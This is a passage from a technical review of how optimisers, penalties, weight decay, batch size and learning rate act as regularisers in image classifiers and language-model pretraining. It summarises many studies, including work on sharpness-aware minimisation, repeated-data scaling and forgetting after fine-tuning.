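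Solving the stated problem more accurately does not seem to help. In an initial experiment, Foret and colleagues restored a second-order term that the update omits, and performance fell. In *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022) took ten uphill steps instead of one. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the best ρ from 0.1 to 0.05 but did not noticeably improve test error.

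The choice of data for the uphill move mattered much more. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, always updating the weights with batches of 128 images. Generalisation improved substantially when the uphill move used the same 128 images as the update, but barely improved when it used the whole training set or a random direction.

This suggests that the relevant regulariser is the worst-case rise in loss on each mini-batch, averaged over mini-batches. For small ρ, it is about ρ times the average length of the mini-batch gradients, or ρ/2 times their average squared length without the division by ‖g‖. Apart from its coefficient, the squared version is the penalty that finite steps create in SGD. Its variance part shrinks as batches grow, which may explain why the full-batch version has so little effect. Novack and colleagues' gradient penalty also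 failed when their micro-batches became too large.

*Implicit Regularization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Scale-Invariant Problems* (2024) states that the benefit of small batches in SAM is not fully understood. Andriushchenko and Flammarion ruled out batch normalisation as the only cause, because small groups still helped in networks without it. They also found that lower sharpness did not guarantee lower test error. SAM with batches of 1,024 reached a flatter minimum than SGD with batches of 128 but had a higher test error, 6.80% against 6.17% on CIFAR-10 and 28.31% against 25.06% on CIFAR-100.

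Using small groups for the uphill move can add to the computing time. *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise* (2025) explains that groups smaller than the batch need separate uphill moves, one after another. Training on several processors avoids the delay because each processor can compute the move for its own share of the batch.

### Why similar penalties behave differently

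The approximate gradient penalty, which Geiping and colleagues also used, uses the difference between the gradient at θ and the gradient at an uphill point θ′ = θ + ε∇L. Karakida and colleagues point out that this difference, divided by ε, is the gradient multiplied by the average Hessian between the two points. On a quadratic loss the Hessian is constant, so ε makes no difference. In image classifiers on CIFAR-10, accuracy was highest with a fairly large ε of about 0.1. The exact penalty gave lower accuracy and took more compute. A version that steps downhill instead of uphill was also less accurate.

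For diagonal linear networks, Karakida and colleagues prove that the penalty acts like a smaller starting point, which favours sparse solutions. A moderate uphill step strengthens this effect, while a downhill step can weaken it. When γ equals ε, the penalised gradient becomes

∇L(θ) + [∇L(θ′) − ∇L(θ)] = ∇L(θ′),

which is SAM without the division by ‖g‖. In the image classifiers, the best settings lay close to γ = ε.

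The same calculation applies to flooding, a method with no penalty term. Flooding trains normally while the loss is above a chosen level and steps uphill whenever it is below. An uphill step followed by a downhill one moves the parameters by −η[∇L(θ + η∇L) − ∇L(θ)], which is a descent step on the approximate gradient penalty. So whether a regulariser counts as explicit can depend on how engineers write the algorithm.

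Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, explain why the exact penalty can fail. The Hessian is the sum of two parts. The Gauss–Newton part treats the network's outputs as if they changed linearly with its weights. The other part, which they call the nonlinear modelling error, comes from the curvature of the outputs and vanishes when the network fits the data perfectly. Consider a network with a single weight w, output w² and target 1. With the loss ½(w² − 1)², its second derivative is

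4w² + 2(w² − 1),

where the first term is the Gauss–Newton part. At the perfect fit w = 1, the parts are 4 and 0. At w = 0.5 they are 1 and −1.5, so the neglected part is the larger one.

Much of that neglected part depends on the second derivative of the network's units. For ReLU units, software sets this derivative to zero everywhere, although the slope jumps from 0 to 1 as the input crosses zero. GELU is a smoothed version of ReLU whose second derivative is defined everywhere. Without a penalty, a ResNet-50 on ImageNet reached 76.8% accuracy with either unit. When Dauphin and colleagues added a penalty on the gradient's length and strengthened it, accuracy with GELU rose up to a coefficient of 0.1, while accuracy with ReLU fell.

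They then changed only the second derivative that the software used. When they gave ReLU an artificial second derivative, shaped like a bump around zero, the penalty worked almost as well as with GELU. When they set GELU's second derivative to zero, the penalty worked poorly, as it had with ReLU. This is direct evidence that the missing information caused the failure, at least in this network. SAM worked with both kinds of unit because it compares gradients at two points. If its uphill move changes a ReLU unit's input from 0.03 to −0.01, the unit switches off and the gradient changes. The exact second derivative at 0.03 does not include that change. The problem may not affect every set-up, since Geiping and colleagues found little difference between exact and approximate penalties in a preliminary test.

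The part of the Hessian that the Gauss–Newton matrix leaves out has a different effect in Hessian penalties. Dauphin and colleagues compared a penalty on the Gauss–Newton trace alone with weight noise and a Hessian trace penalty, which both include that part. The Gauss–Newton penalty improved ImageNet accuracy by 1.6%, while the other two helped little. For cross-entropy, the Gauss–Newton penalty is the Fisher penalty that Jastrzębski and colleagues and Novack and colleagues used.

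When a network fits its training data perfectly, its Hessian trace and Gauss–Newton trace are equal, so the two penalties rank all perfectly fitting networks in the same order. Their different results must come from the path that training takes, so engineers cannot choose a replacement penalty only by which final solutions it favours.

### Preferences that no penalty of a given kind can match

For any trained network that fits its data, there is always an explicit penalty that would select the same network, such as the squared distance from that network's weights. This penalty is useless in practice because defining it requires training the network first. The fourth premise is substantive only if it concerns a single penalty that must work across datasets and starting points, and the negative results are about such penalties.

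Several of them come from matrix completion, in which a deep linear network fills in the missing entries of a matrix. Its estimate of the full matrix, W, is the product of its weight matrices. With small initial weights and small steps, gradient descent tends to find a W of low rank. Under an earlier conjecture, gradient descent minimises the nuclear norm of W, the sum of its singular values, which is a standard substitute for rank.

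Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, proved this at any depth for the special case where the measurement matrices commute and training reaches an exact fit. They also constructed instances of this case where the solution is not even a local minimum of the Schatten quasi-norms with exponent p below one, which approximate rank more closely, so these quasi-norms cannot be a general description.

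The evidence that gradient descent does not minimise the nuclear norm is experimental. When training used few of the matrix's entries, gradient descent found solutions with a larger nuclear norm than necessary but a lower effective rank. Analysis by Arora and colleagues suggests that this happens because, in a network with D layers, each singular value grows at a rate proportional to its own size raised to the power 2 − 2/D. A singular value 10 times as large as another therefore tends to grow 10 times as fast with two layers and about 22 times as fast with three, so a few large values dominate.

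Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, settled the question for all norms with a 2 × 2 matrix. Three entries are known, and x is to be predicted:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | x | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 |

The product of the two singular values is 1 for every x. At x = 0 both equal 1, while at x = 10 they are about 10.1 and 0.099, so the matrix is much closer to rank one. The matrix approaches rank one only as x grows without limit, so no norm can stay small. Razin and Cohen prove that, with probability at least one half over small random starting weights, driving the loss to zero sends every norm and quasi-norm towards infinity.

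Weight decay would do the opposite. The smallest total squared weight with which a two-layer network can represent W is twice W's nuclear norm. That norm is √(x² + 4) in this example, so a small weight penalty would favour x = 0. The theorem does not rule out penalties based on rank, and Razin and Cohen suggest that minimising rank may be a better description. Both papers analyse infinitely small steps without gradient noise, so their results limit what penalties can copy in general but do not address the benefit of large steps or noise.

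*Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) analyses full-batch Adam on classification tasks, with a focus on step size. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, its loss can keep falling as its weights grow, which leaves open the direction the weights take. Gradient descent favours directions with a large margin, where every example gets a high score relative to the size of the weights. The type of margin depends on how one measures that size.

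For a network with D layers and a learning rate proportional to t^α at time t, Gronich and Vardi find three cases:

| Learning rate exponent | With three layers | What Adam favours |
|---|---|---|
| α < 1/D − 1 | α < −0.67 | A large margin relative to the largest weight |
| 1/D − 1 ≤ α ≤ 1/D − 1/2 | −0.67 ≤ α ≤ −0.17 | The same, if the gradient's direction settles with no zero entries |
| α > 1/D − 1/2 | α > −0.17 | A margin that depends on the run |

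A constant learning rate has α = 0, so it falls in the last case for any network with more than two layers. In that case, the gradients shrink so quickly that the early ones never become negligible in Adam's running average of squared gradients. The ratios between the average's entries converge to values that depend on the whole run, including the starting point. Adam then behaves like gradient descent with momentum and a fixed scale for each weight, and the margin it favours depends on those scales.

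The negative theorem concerns a single function R of the weights. R qualifies if, for every dataset and every suitable run, Adam's final direction satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising R while giving each example a score of at least one. In linear networks with one unit per layer, only a constant R qualifies. In wider linear networks, Gronich and Vardi prove that no non-constant convex R qualifies, which rules out all squared norms. They do not rule out non-convex functions in wider networks, or a penalty that depends on the run.

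The theory also omits a small constant that practical versions of Adam add when dividing by the square root of the running average of squared gradients. In experiments with three-layer ReLU networks on MNIST, this constant began to affect the margins late in training, but the differences between schedules lasted until the end.

### Estimating a penalty from trained networks

Rudoler and colleagues estimate a penalty in cases where nobody can derive one. They assume that the trained weights minimise the sum of the loss L and a penalty R, so the gradients of L and R must cancel at those weights. They choose a family of penalties, such as λ‖θ‖², and find the coefficients for which the gradient of R comes closest to cancelling the measured gradient of L.

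The method recovered known penalties on absolute and squared weights, except when the penalties were very weak or very strong. It also recovered the effect of stopping gradient descent early in linear regression, which in theory is exactly equivalent to a penalty θᵀΛθ. In the test with ten weights, the symmetric matrix Λ had 55 free entries, but one trained model gave only ten equations. Combining ten models trained on different datasets recovered the whole matrix. A simpler diagonal matrix, fitted to one model, differed from the theoretical matrix but still reproduced that model's weights when used as a penalty. Reproducing one model's weights is therefore weak evidence that the estimated penalty describes the algorithm.

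Dropout was harder to copy. For networks trained on MNIST, a penalty on squared weights accounted for only a small part of the remaining loss gradient. Retraining with the fitted penalty instead of dropout did not recover the original test performance. This result rules out only the simple penalty the researchers tried, and a richer one might work.

The method can also miss the kind of regularisation in dispute here. When a network fits its training data perfectly, the loss gradient is zero, so the trained weights alone give an estimate of zero for λ‖θ‖², however strongly the algorithm was biased towards that fit over others. Rudoler and colleagues can instead use the steps taken during training, but then the estimate depends on what they compare the steps with.

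Engineers who know which penalty they want can apply it by changing the optimiser instead of adding the penalty to the loss. Azizan, Lale and Hassibi did this in *Beyond Implicit Regularization*. In networks with far more weights than examples, their optimiser provably ends close to the minimum of the loss plus any chosen convex function of the weights. It takes almost no more computation than SGD, and it generalised better than SGD or weight decay when some training labels were wrong. This could remove the extra computation that convex penalties require, but gradient and Hessian penalties are generally not convex.

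### Weight decay as a hard case

D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues argue in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2023) that weight decay helps mainly by changing how training proceeds, even though under SGD it is the same as adding an explicit penalty, (λ/2)‖θ‖², to the loss. They trained a ResNet-18 for five million steps on 10,000 to five million images. Weight decay reduced test error both when the network saw each image 500 times and when it saw each image only once, where overfitting cannot explain the benefit.

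One study of training on repeated data compared large and small learning rates on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, then lowered the rate to 0.001 in every run. Runs with the same penalty strength λ ended with the same training loss and weight length, and therefore the same value of the penalised objective, but those that began with a large learning rate had lower test error. The objective alone therefore cannot explain the difference in test error.

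D'Angelo and colleagues propose that weight decay keeps gradient noise from vanishing. With two classes and cross-entropy, if the network classifies an example correctly by a margin m, the slope of the loss has size 1/(1 + e^m), which is about 0.018 at m = 4 and 0.0003 at m = 8. Without weight decay, the weights can keep growing, which raises m until the gradients and their noise almost vanish. Weight decay stops this growth, which lets large steps sustain the label-noise effect described earlier. The researchers conjecture that this favours networks whose outputs respond less strongly to changes in the weights.

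In their experiments, combinations of η and λ with the same product ηλ gave similar test errors, and the best product on Tiny-ImageNet was about 0.005. This supports the idea that η and λ interact, but the conjecture is unproven. Averages of the weights during training followed the predicted pattern, but the final networks, after the learning rate had fallen, showed the opposite pattern. The researchers suggest that lowering the rate changes the noise, which in turn changes the solution that training tends to reach.

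They found a different benefit in GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on web text with almost no repetition. Training and validation loss were nearly equal even without weight decay, so there was little overfitting to prevent. Weight decay still lowered the final training loss. They used AdamW, a version of Adam that shrinks the weights directly, but adding the penalty to the loss instead had the same benefit. Smaller weights make each step larger relative to the weights, which raises the effective learning rate η/‖θ‖. This speeds up progress but adds noise until the schedule lowers the rate.

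To test this explanation, D'Angelo and colleagues removed weight decay and adjusted the learning rate throughout training to give the same effective rate. The whole loss curve matched that of the run with weight decay. A learning rate schedule therefore reproduced the effect of an explicit penalty, which is the reverse of the replacement in the fourth premise.

The match held only in 32-bit arithmetic. In bfloat16, a less precise format that is standard for language models, the runs without weight decay diverged. With longer text passages and a learning rate of 0.001, every bfloat16 run without weight decay also diverged, while weight decay kept training stable. The paper's abstract calls weight decay "never useful as an explicit regularizer", but its conclusion says "seldom", which better fits experiments on small models.

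## Learning rate, noise and penalties in language models

Language models usually go through their text only about once during pretraining, the main phase of training, whereas image classifiers usually see each example many times. A model that never sees the same passage twice has little opportunity to overfit, so it isn't obvious what large steps, gradient noise or penalties could prevent. Regularisation matters more when text is scarce and developers repeat it. Flatness also becomes useful, for a different reason, when someone changes the weights of the finished model.

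### One pass through the text

In a single pass over the training data, every mini-batch consists of text the model has not seen, so its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the loss on new text. Roberts's argument for the benefit of noise doesn't apply here, because it concerned the gap between training loss and loss on new text that opens when training reuses examples. Noise could still help by leading training to a better region of the loss than it would reach with less noise.

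In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) compared batch sizes after equal numbers of updates, using two image classifiers and a small GPT-2 model trained on C4, a large collection of web text. When the training data repeated, small batches eventually reached a lower loss on held-out data than large ones, as in earlier work. In single-pass training, large batches did better throughout.

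That comparison favours large batches, which process more data per update. In a more informative experiment, Vyas and colleagues trained with small batches for a while and then switched to large ones. The loss dropped sharply and then followed the curve of a run that had used large batches from the start, shifted in time. If noise had led the network to a different kind of solution, the two curves should have stayed apart. The networks also computed similar functions once the noise levels were equal. The researchers conclude that noisy runs stay close to the path that noise-free gradient descent would take, which they call the golden path.

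On the quadratic loss L = ½hx², this is exactly true on average. With a random gradient error ξ, one step gives

x → (1 − ηh)x − ηξ.

Because the noise ξ averages to zero, the average of x follows gradient descent on a quadratic loss. The noise only adds variance, which raises the expected loss. The drift from label noise comes from changes in curvature, but a quadratic loss has constant curvature. That drift takes about 1/η² steps, so a single pass over the data may end before it has much effect.

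A regulariser can be useful even when a model isn't overfitting. Vyas and colleagues found that weight decay could improve single-pass training, which fits D'Angelo and colleagues' view that weight decay works in this setting by changing the effective learning rate.

### Rules from image classification

Xiao (2024), in *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning*, tested whether three habits from image classification carry over to language models: adding an L2 penalty, using the largest stable learning rate and using small batches. On ImageNet, an L2 penalty lowered a ResNet-50's training accuracy from about 85.6% to 80.7% but raised its test accuracy from 70.3% to 76.4%, as a regulariser should. The results for a language model with 151 million parameters were different:

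| Method | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2.980 |
| L2 penalty in the loss | 2.975 |
| Weight decay | 2.952 |
| Both | 2.983 |

An L2 penalty and weight decay are equivalent under SGD but not under Adam. Adam weakens the penalty's effect on weights with large gradients, whereas AdamW's weight decay shrinks every weight by the same fraction. In Xiao's test, only weight decay helped, and it adds no term to the loss. D'Angelo and colleagues found the same benefit from both methods in a similar model, but Xiao tried only a small L2 penalty, which may explain the difference.

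The best learning rate for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 was close to the largest at which training remained stable. For language models it was far below that limit, even when Xiao changed the optimiser, schedule, batch size or model size. This weakens the case for pushing learning rates to the limit, but it doesn't show that large learning rates have no regularising effect. Sadrtdinov and colleagues found that image classifiers, too, did best with learning rates near the bottom of the range between those that converge and those that diverge.

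Xiao also found that language models did worse with very small batches as well as very large ones. Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, traced the penalty for small batches to a setting of Adam. At β₂ = 0.95, a gradient's weight in the running average of squared gradients halves about every 13.5 steps. With batches of 512 sequences, that is about 6,900 sequences of text, but with one sequence per batch it is only about 14. To keep the memory the same length in text when the batch size changes from B to B′, they replace β₂ with

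β₂^(B′/B).

Under this rule, reducing the batch size from 512 sequences to one changes 0.95 to about 0.9999. When Marek and colleagues repeated Xiao's experiment with the rule and no other tuning, batches of 16 and 32 did as well as batches of 128 and 256.

They then tuned the learning rate and memory settings of four optimisers on a model with 30 million parameters. All four reached their lowest loss with one sequence per batch. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, Adam with one sequence per batch beat AdamW with 512, but the AdamW run used published settings that they had not tuned. When they tuned both learning rates in a 124-million-parameter model, the two optimisers tied, so part of the gain in the larger model may come from the untuned AdamW settings.

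These comparisons hold the amount of text fixed, so small batches get many more updates. Marek and colleagues explain the results through optimisation. Large batches allow few updates, so each step has to be long, and a long step relies on the gradient staying accurate far from where it was computed. A regularising effect isn't needed to explain the results, since training and test loss are already almost equal. The results are also compatible with those of Vyas and colleagues, because small batches provide more updates for the same text, even though noise makes each update less effective.

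### Batches that grow during training

If gradient noise late in training improved the final model, averaging it out with larger batches should make the model worse. Fazla, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026) tested such a schedule in *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?*, using the open OLMo2 models and about 20 tokens of C4 text per parameter. At random points around the starting weights, they found that gradient variance grew with distance from the start. Their schedule therefore begins with small batches and enlarges them as the weights move away. The table gives the loss on held-out text.

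| Parameters | Small batches | Large batches | Growing batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.461 | 3.514 | 3.435 |
| 600 million | 2.919 | 2.871 | 2.848 |
| 1 billion | 2.685 | 2.670 | 2.633 |

Growing batches gave the lowest loss at every size and needed only 5% to 9% as many updates as small batches. The results show no sign that noisy gradient estimates help late in training. However, the schedule also raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, so the runs differ in step size as well as noise. The researchers tuned the learning rate only for small batches, which should have favoured the small-batch runs.

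Small batches worked better than large ones in models with 100 million parameters, but worse at 600 million and above. Xiao calls such reversals scaling law crossovers, and they are hard to predict. In one case, curves fitted to smaller runs predicted that one training recipe would overtake another at 4,000 to 5,000 exaflops (a measure of total computation), but it did so at 200 to 300. Most experiments on regularisation in language models use models with at most a few billion parameters, so their results may not hold for the largest models.

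### Strong weight decay when text repeats

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) pointed out that the computation used for pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by about 3%. They asked how best to train when text is scarce but computation is not, and limited their main experiments to 200 million tokens. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, both extra passes over the text and extra parameters eventually raised the loss on held-out text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the learning rate and the number of passes.

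They then tuned weight decay together with these two settings:

| Parameters | Best weight decay | Best learning rate | Best number of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 0.003 | 16 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 0.003 | 16 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 0.001 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 0.001 | 8 |

At a learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 3.2 takes about 220 steps to halve a weight that receives no other updates. The usual weight decay of 0.1 takes about 6,900 steps. With the stronger weight decay, larger models were consistently better, and the loss closely followed 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, where N is the number of parameters in billions.

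The best strength of weight decay also depends on whether a model will be used alone or averaged with others. Kim and colleagues averaged the predictions of separately trained 300-million-parameter models and estimated that the loss would approach 3.27 as they added more models, compared with a limit of 3.43 for a single model of any size. Averaging worked best when each model was trained with more passes over the data and less weight decay than the best single model, possibly because averaging removes some of each model's overfitting.

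Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, separate the cost of repetition from the other sources of loss. The simplest version of their formula is

L = E + A/N^α + C/D^β + P × R × N/U.

The first three terms are the usual scaling law for fresh text, with N parameters and D total training tokens. In the last term, U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and P measures how harmful repetition is. For a model with 250 million parameters and 100 million unique tokens, N/U is 2.5, so five passes (R = 4) add 10P to the loss. A more flexible version fits better and makes each additional pass more harmful than the last.

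Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0, with the other training settings unchanged, reduced P by about 70% but raised the loss of single-pass training at every compute budget. An explicit regulariser should have both effects, because it reduces overfitting by giving up some fit. D'Angelo and colleagues' conclusion that weight decay is seldom useful as an explicit regulariser therefore doesn't extend to heavily repeated text.

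The formula predicts that, with 250 million different tokens, strong weight decay will start to outperform the usual setting at about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. To test such predictions, Lovelace and colleagues trained models using the size and number of passes over the data that the formula recommended for each setting. The table gives their perplexity, where lower is better.

| Different tokens | Operations | Weight decay 0.1 | Weight decay 1.0 |
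|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 23.38 | 22.93 |
| 250 million | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 22.91 | 21.66 |
| 250 million | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 23.13 | 20.34 |
| 500 million | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 18.52 | 18.75 |
| 500 million | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 18.16 | 16.63 |

The two settings performed similarly near the predicted crossovers, at about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations for the smaller dataset and 1 × 10¹⁹ for the larger one. With more compute, strong weight decay was clearly better.

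### Hiding words from the model

Hiding part of the input is another way to limit memorisation. Researchers had reported that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens, do better on repeated text than ordinary models, which predict the next token. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that much of this advantage came from weak regularisation of the ordinary models. When 257-million-parameter models were trained on 100 million different tokens with weight decay of 0.1, the diffusion model's loss was 3.60 and the ordinary model's was 3.88. With much stronger weight decay, the losses fell to 3.48 and 3.42 respectively. The diffusion figure is an upper bound on the model's true loss, so the two are roughly comparable.

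Xu and colleagues then added hidden tokens to ordinary training. Let x be a passage and x̃ a copy in which random tokens are masked. The new objective is

L(x) + λL(x̃),

where both terms measure how well the model predicts the next token. They suggest that masking stops the model from recognising a passage by incidental details and recalling what came next.

With strong weight decay already in place, the extra term lowered the loss in every paired run. The average gain grew from about 0.006 at 72 million parameters to 0.03 at 1.4 billion, where the loss fell from 3.347 to 3.317. The researchers estimate that this is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much distinct text when 200 to 400 million tokens are available. The method needs a second calculation for each batch but doesn't slow down the finished model. Although masking is random, its benefit can come from how it changes the average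 loss, as with the image augmentation that Fort and colleagues studied. That makes it an explicit regulariser, and it is useful even alongside a well-tuned weight penalty.

### Whether small batches help through noise

Batch size also affects how much a model can learn from repeated text. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, trained models on one billion unique tokens and tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of passes separately for each batch size. The lowest loss came with batches of about 64 sequences, well below the 512 to 2,048 common for models of similar size. Reducing the batch size from 512 to 64 lowered the loss from 3.416 to 3.332 for a model with 153 million parameters and from 3.124 to 2.977 for one with 1.5 billion. Repeating the larger model's runs with different samples of text changed the loss by at most about 0.006.

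Min considers gradient noise the likely cause, and the training curves partly support this. Early on, the model trained with batches of 512 had a higher training loss than the one trained with batches of 64, because it had made fewer updates. Later its training loss was lower, but its loss on held-out text remained higher and eventually rose, which poor optimisation can't explain. Vyas and colleagues saw a similar advantage for small batches when they trained a GPT-2 model on repeated text.

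Explicit regularisation also replaced part of the benefit of small batches. Min repacked the documents into new sequences on every pass, used the same weights to represent input and output tokens, and applied weight decay to those weights. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, these changes reduced the gap between batches of 512 and 64 from 0.147 to 0.084. In the two smaller models, they also raised the best batch size from 64 to 128. If small batches regularise, they should be less necessary alongside other regularisers.

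Other results fit the noise explanation less well. Batches of 16 reached a lower training loss than batches of 64 but a higher loss on held-out text. If noise simply regularised training, the smaller batches should have overfitted less. Min attributes the result to their additional updates. The best learning rate was also 0.001 for batches of 64 and 0.002 for batches of 256. Under the square-root rule for Adam, quadrupling the batch size and doubling the learning rate should leave the effect of noise about the same, yet the losses were 2.977 and 3.037. The comparison isn't exact, because Min tried learning rates only in steps of a factor of two and kept β₂ at 0.95 throughout, which made Adam's memory cover four times as much text at the larger batch size.

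The most direct test would be to add suitable noise to large batches, as Mori and Ueda did for image classifiers. Min tried this, but the gradients repeatedly spiked and training never became stable. Noise remains a plausible explanation for the effect of batch size on repeated text, but no experiment has isolated its effect.

Small batches have a disadvantage when time is short, because many processors can share the work of a large batch. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a large batch on 64 processors gave the lowest loss when there was time for only about 8,000 updates. With time for 32,000, a smaller batch on 16 processors did better. An explicit penalty that worked equally well at large batch sizes could therefore save time even if it required more computation.

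### When the weights change after pretraining

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model, which means training it further on a smaller set of specialised text. They may also quantise it, storing each weight with fewer bits to make the model cheaper to run. Both operations change the weights by some vector Δ and can damage what the model learned before. The resulting rise in the pretraining loss is a measure of forgetting. To second order,

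L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + ∇L·Δ + ½ΔᵀHΔ.

After long pretraining the gradient is small, so the last term dominates. If κ = ΔᵀHΔ/‖Δ‖² is the curvature in the direction of the change, then

forgetting ≈ ½‖Δ‖²κ.

In the two-parameter model at (3, 1/3), the curvature is 1/9 in the direction of a and 9 in the direction of b, so the effect of a change on the loss depends on its direction as well as its size. Adding 0.1 to a raises the loss by about 0.0006, while adding 0.1 to b raises it by 0.045.

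Dinh and colleagues' rescaling objection is weaker here. The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) make the same predictions, but adding 0.1 to b raises the loss by 0.005 at the first and 0.5 at the second. The objection still partly applies to quantisation, because 4-bit formats usually round weights relative to the largest one in a block, and a 5% error in b has the same effect at both points.

In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) tried explicit and implicit ways to reduce this curvature. The explicit method was SAM, which lowers the loss at a nearby uphill point. The implicit methods were a higher peak learning rate and a shorter annealing period, the final phase in which the learning rate falls. Small steps allow sharpness to rise, so both changes should keep it lower. They compared models after fine-tuning them to the same loss on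 the new task. The table shows results for a model with 60 million parameters, pretrained on 192 billion tokens and fine-tuned on StarCoder, a collection of program code.

| Change to pretraining | Effect on forgetting | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SAM instead of AdamW | 80% less | About twice the computation per step |
| Higher peak learning rate | Less at each higher rate | Higher pretraining loss above a moderate rate |
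| Shorter annealing | Least at 5% of training, the shortest they tried | Pretraining loss was lowest at 20% |

Fine-tuning raised the pretraining loss by about 0.5 after training with AdamW, compared with 0.1 after SAM. SAM still led to less forgetting when Watts and colleagues compared models with equal pretraining losses, to test whether it helps only by training more slowly, which would act like early stopping. SAM also reduced the damage from 4-bit quantisation, as did higher learning rates and shorter annealing.

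Using SAM only during annealing kept much of the benefit and added about 10% to the computation. The researchers tried a similar approach on OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on four trillion tokens, by training it on another 50 billion with either SAM or the standard optimiser. The SAM version scored slightly lower on general benchmarks, 42.9 against 43.2. After fine-tuning on MetaMath, a set of mathematics problems, it lost 31% less benchmark performance than the standard version, and after 4-bit quantisation it lost 40% less. It also forgot less after fine-tuning on two other datasets, but not after fine-tuning on MusicPile, a collection of text about music.

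Measurements of the Hessian in the 60-million-parameter models partly support the formula. SAM and higher learning rates both lowered the curvature in the direction of fine-tuning. But the formula usually overestimated the loss after fine-tuning, especially after long pretraining or with large fine-tuning steps, so it works better as a rough upper bound than as a precise prediction.

### Why longer pretraining can make a model more fragile

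Springer and colleagues reported in 2025 that longer pretraining can improve a model but leave it worse after fine-tuning, which they called catastrophic overtraining. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) looked for an explanation in learning rates, starting with the rate used for fine-tuning. They fine-tuned four models with about a billion parameters each on conversations intended to teach helpful and harmless behaviour. At equal training loss on the new data, models fine-tuned with higher learning rates scored lower on six tests of general ability. Here too the learning rate affects which of several equally well-fitting solutions training finds, but in this case large steps lead to solutions with worse general ability.

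Their explanation compares how much a step lowers the loss with how much it changes the model's internal features. Doubling a step roughly doubles the change in the features but less than doubles the fall in the loss. Suppose a step of size s changes the features by s and lowers the loss by s − ½s². A step of 0.2 lowers the loss by 0.18, so the features change by about 1.1 per unit of loss reduction. A step of 1 lowers the loss by 0.5, so the features change by 2 per unit. Small steps can therefore reach the same loss while changing the features less.

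The learning rate in pretraining has the opposite effect. Rofin and colleagues estimated sharpness by adding random noise to the weights and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. In two models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM 3B, the learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining and fell at the end. Estimated sharpness stayed flat until the rate began to fall, then rose steeply. In SmolLM, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues conclude that the falling learning rate, rather than the number of tokens alone, drives overtraining.

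They acknowledge that the evidence is correlational, so it can't establish that the falling learning rate causes the rise in sharpness. Their estimate of sharpness also responds to curvature in all directions, but the 2/η limit applies only to the direction of greatest curvature. They checked the estimate against true sharpness only in a model with 14 million parameters.

Watts and colleagues provide stronger causal evidence, because they changed the peak learning rate and the annealing period directly. But their results also suggest that the falling learning rate doesn't fully explain why models become fragile. The rate fell during all their standard runs, yet models became more fragile as pretraining grew from 12 to 192 billion tokens. Longer runs also take more steps at low learning rates, so these experiments don't fully separate the effect of low rates from that of longer training.

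## Should an optimiser only optimise?

Engineers may want a property that the training loss doesn't measure, such as the resistance to forgetting that Watts and colleagues studied. They can add a term for it to the loss or choose an optimiser that tends to produce it. Tengyu Ma argued for the first approach in a talk at the Institute for Advanced Study in October 2019. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues argued for the second in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025).

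### The case for separation

Research on implicit regularisation has to establish that algorithms prefer solutions of low complexity, and that such solutions generalise well. Ma argued that poor understanding of generalisation therefore holds back the study of optimisation. A faster optimiser is not necessarily progress, because the networks it trains may generalise worse. He also observed that simpler and more explicit methods can replace all the deep learning algorithms that theorists know how to analyse. He proposed choosing a measure of complexity, adding it to the loss and letting the optimiser minimise the sum.

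One of Ma's examples is a two-layer network on a classification task with d input dimensions. Without a penalty, and with certain starting weights, training gives the same result as a model with fixed features, which needs at least on the order of d² examples. Adding a penalty on squared weights reduces this to about d. For d = 100, that is a factor of about 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. However, the reduction to about d assumes that the optimiser finds the best solution, and the available proof that it does requires the network's width to go to infinity. Separating regularisation from optimisation can leave the optimiser with a harder problem, and Ma listed the optimisation of regularised losses among his open questions.

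Ma derived his own penalties from bounds on the gap between training and test error. In a linear classifier, the margin of an example is its distance from the decision boundary. With weights (3, 4) and input (2, 1), it is (3 × 2 + 4 × 1)/5 = 2. For deep networks he used the all-layer margin, m, which is the size of the smallest disturbance to the network's layers that makes the prediction wrong. The bound depends on the average of 1/m², so an example with a margin of 0.5 contributes 4, 16 times as much as one with a margin of 2. Engineers can also penalise complexity more strongly on rare classes, where networks generalise worse, which they can't do by changing the learning rate or batch size.

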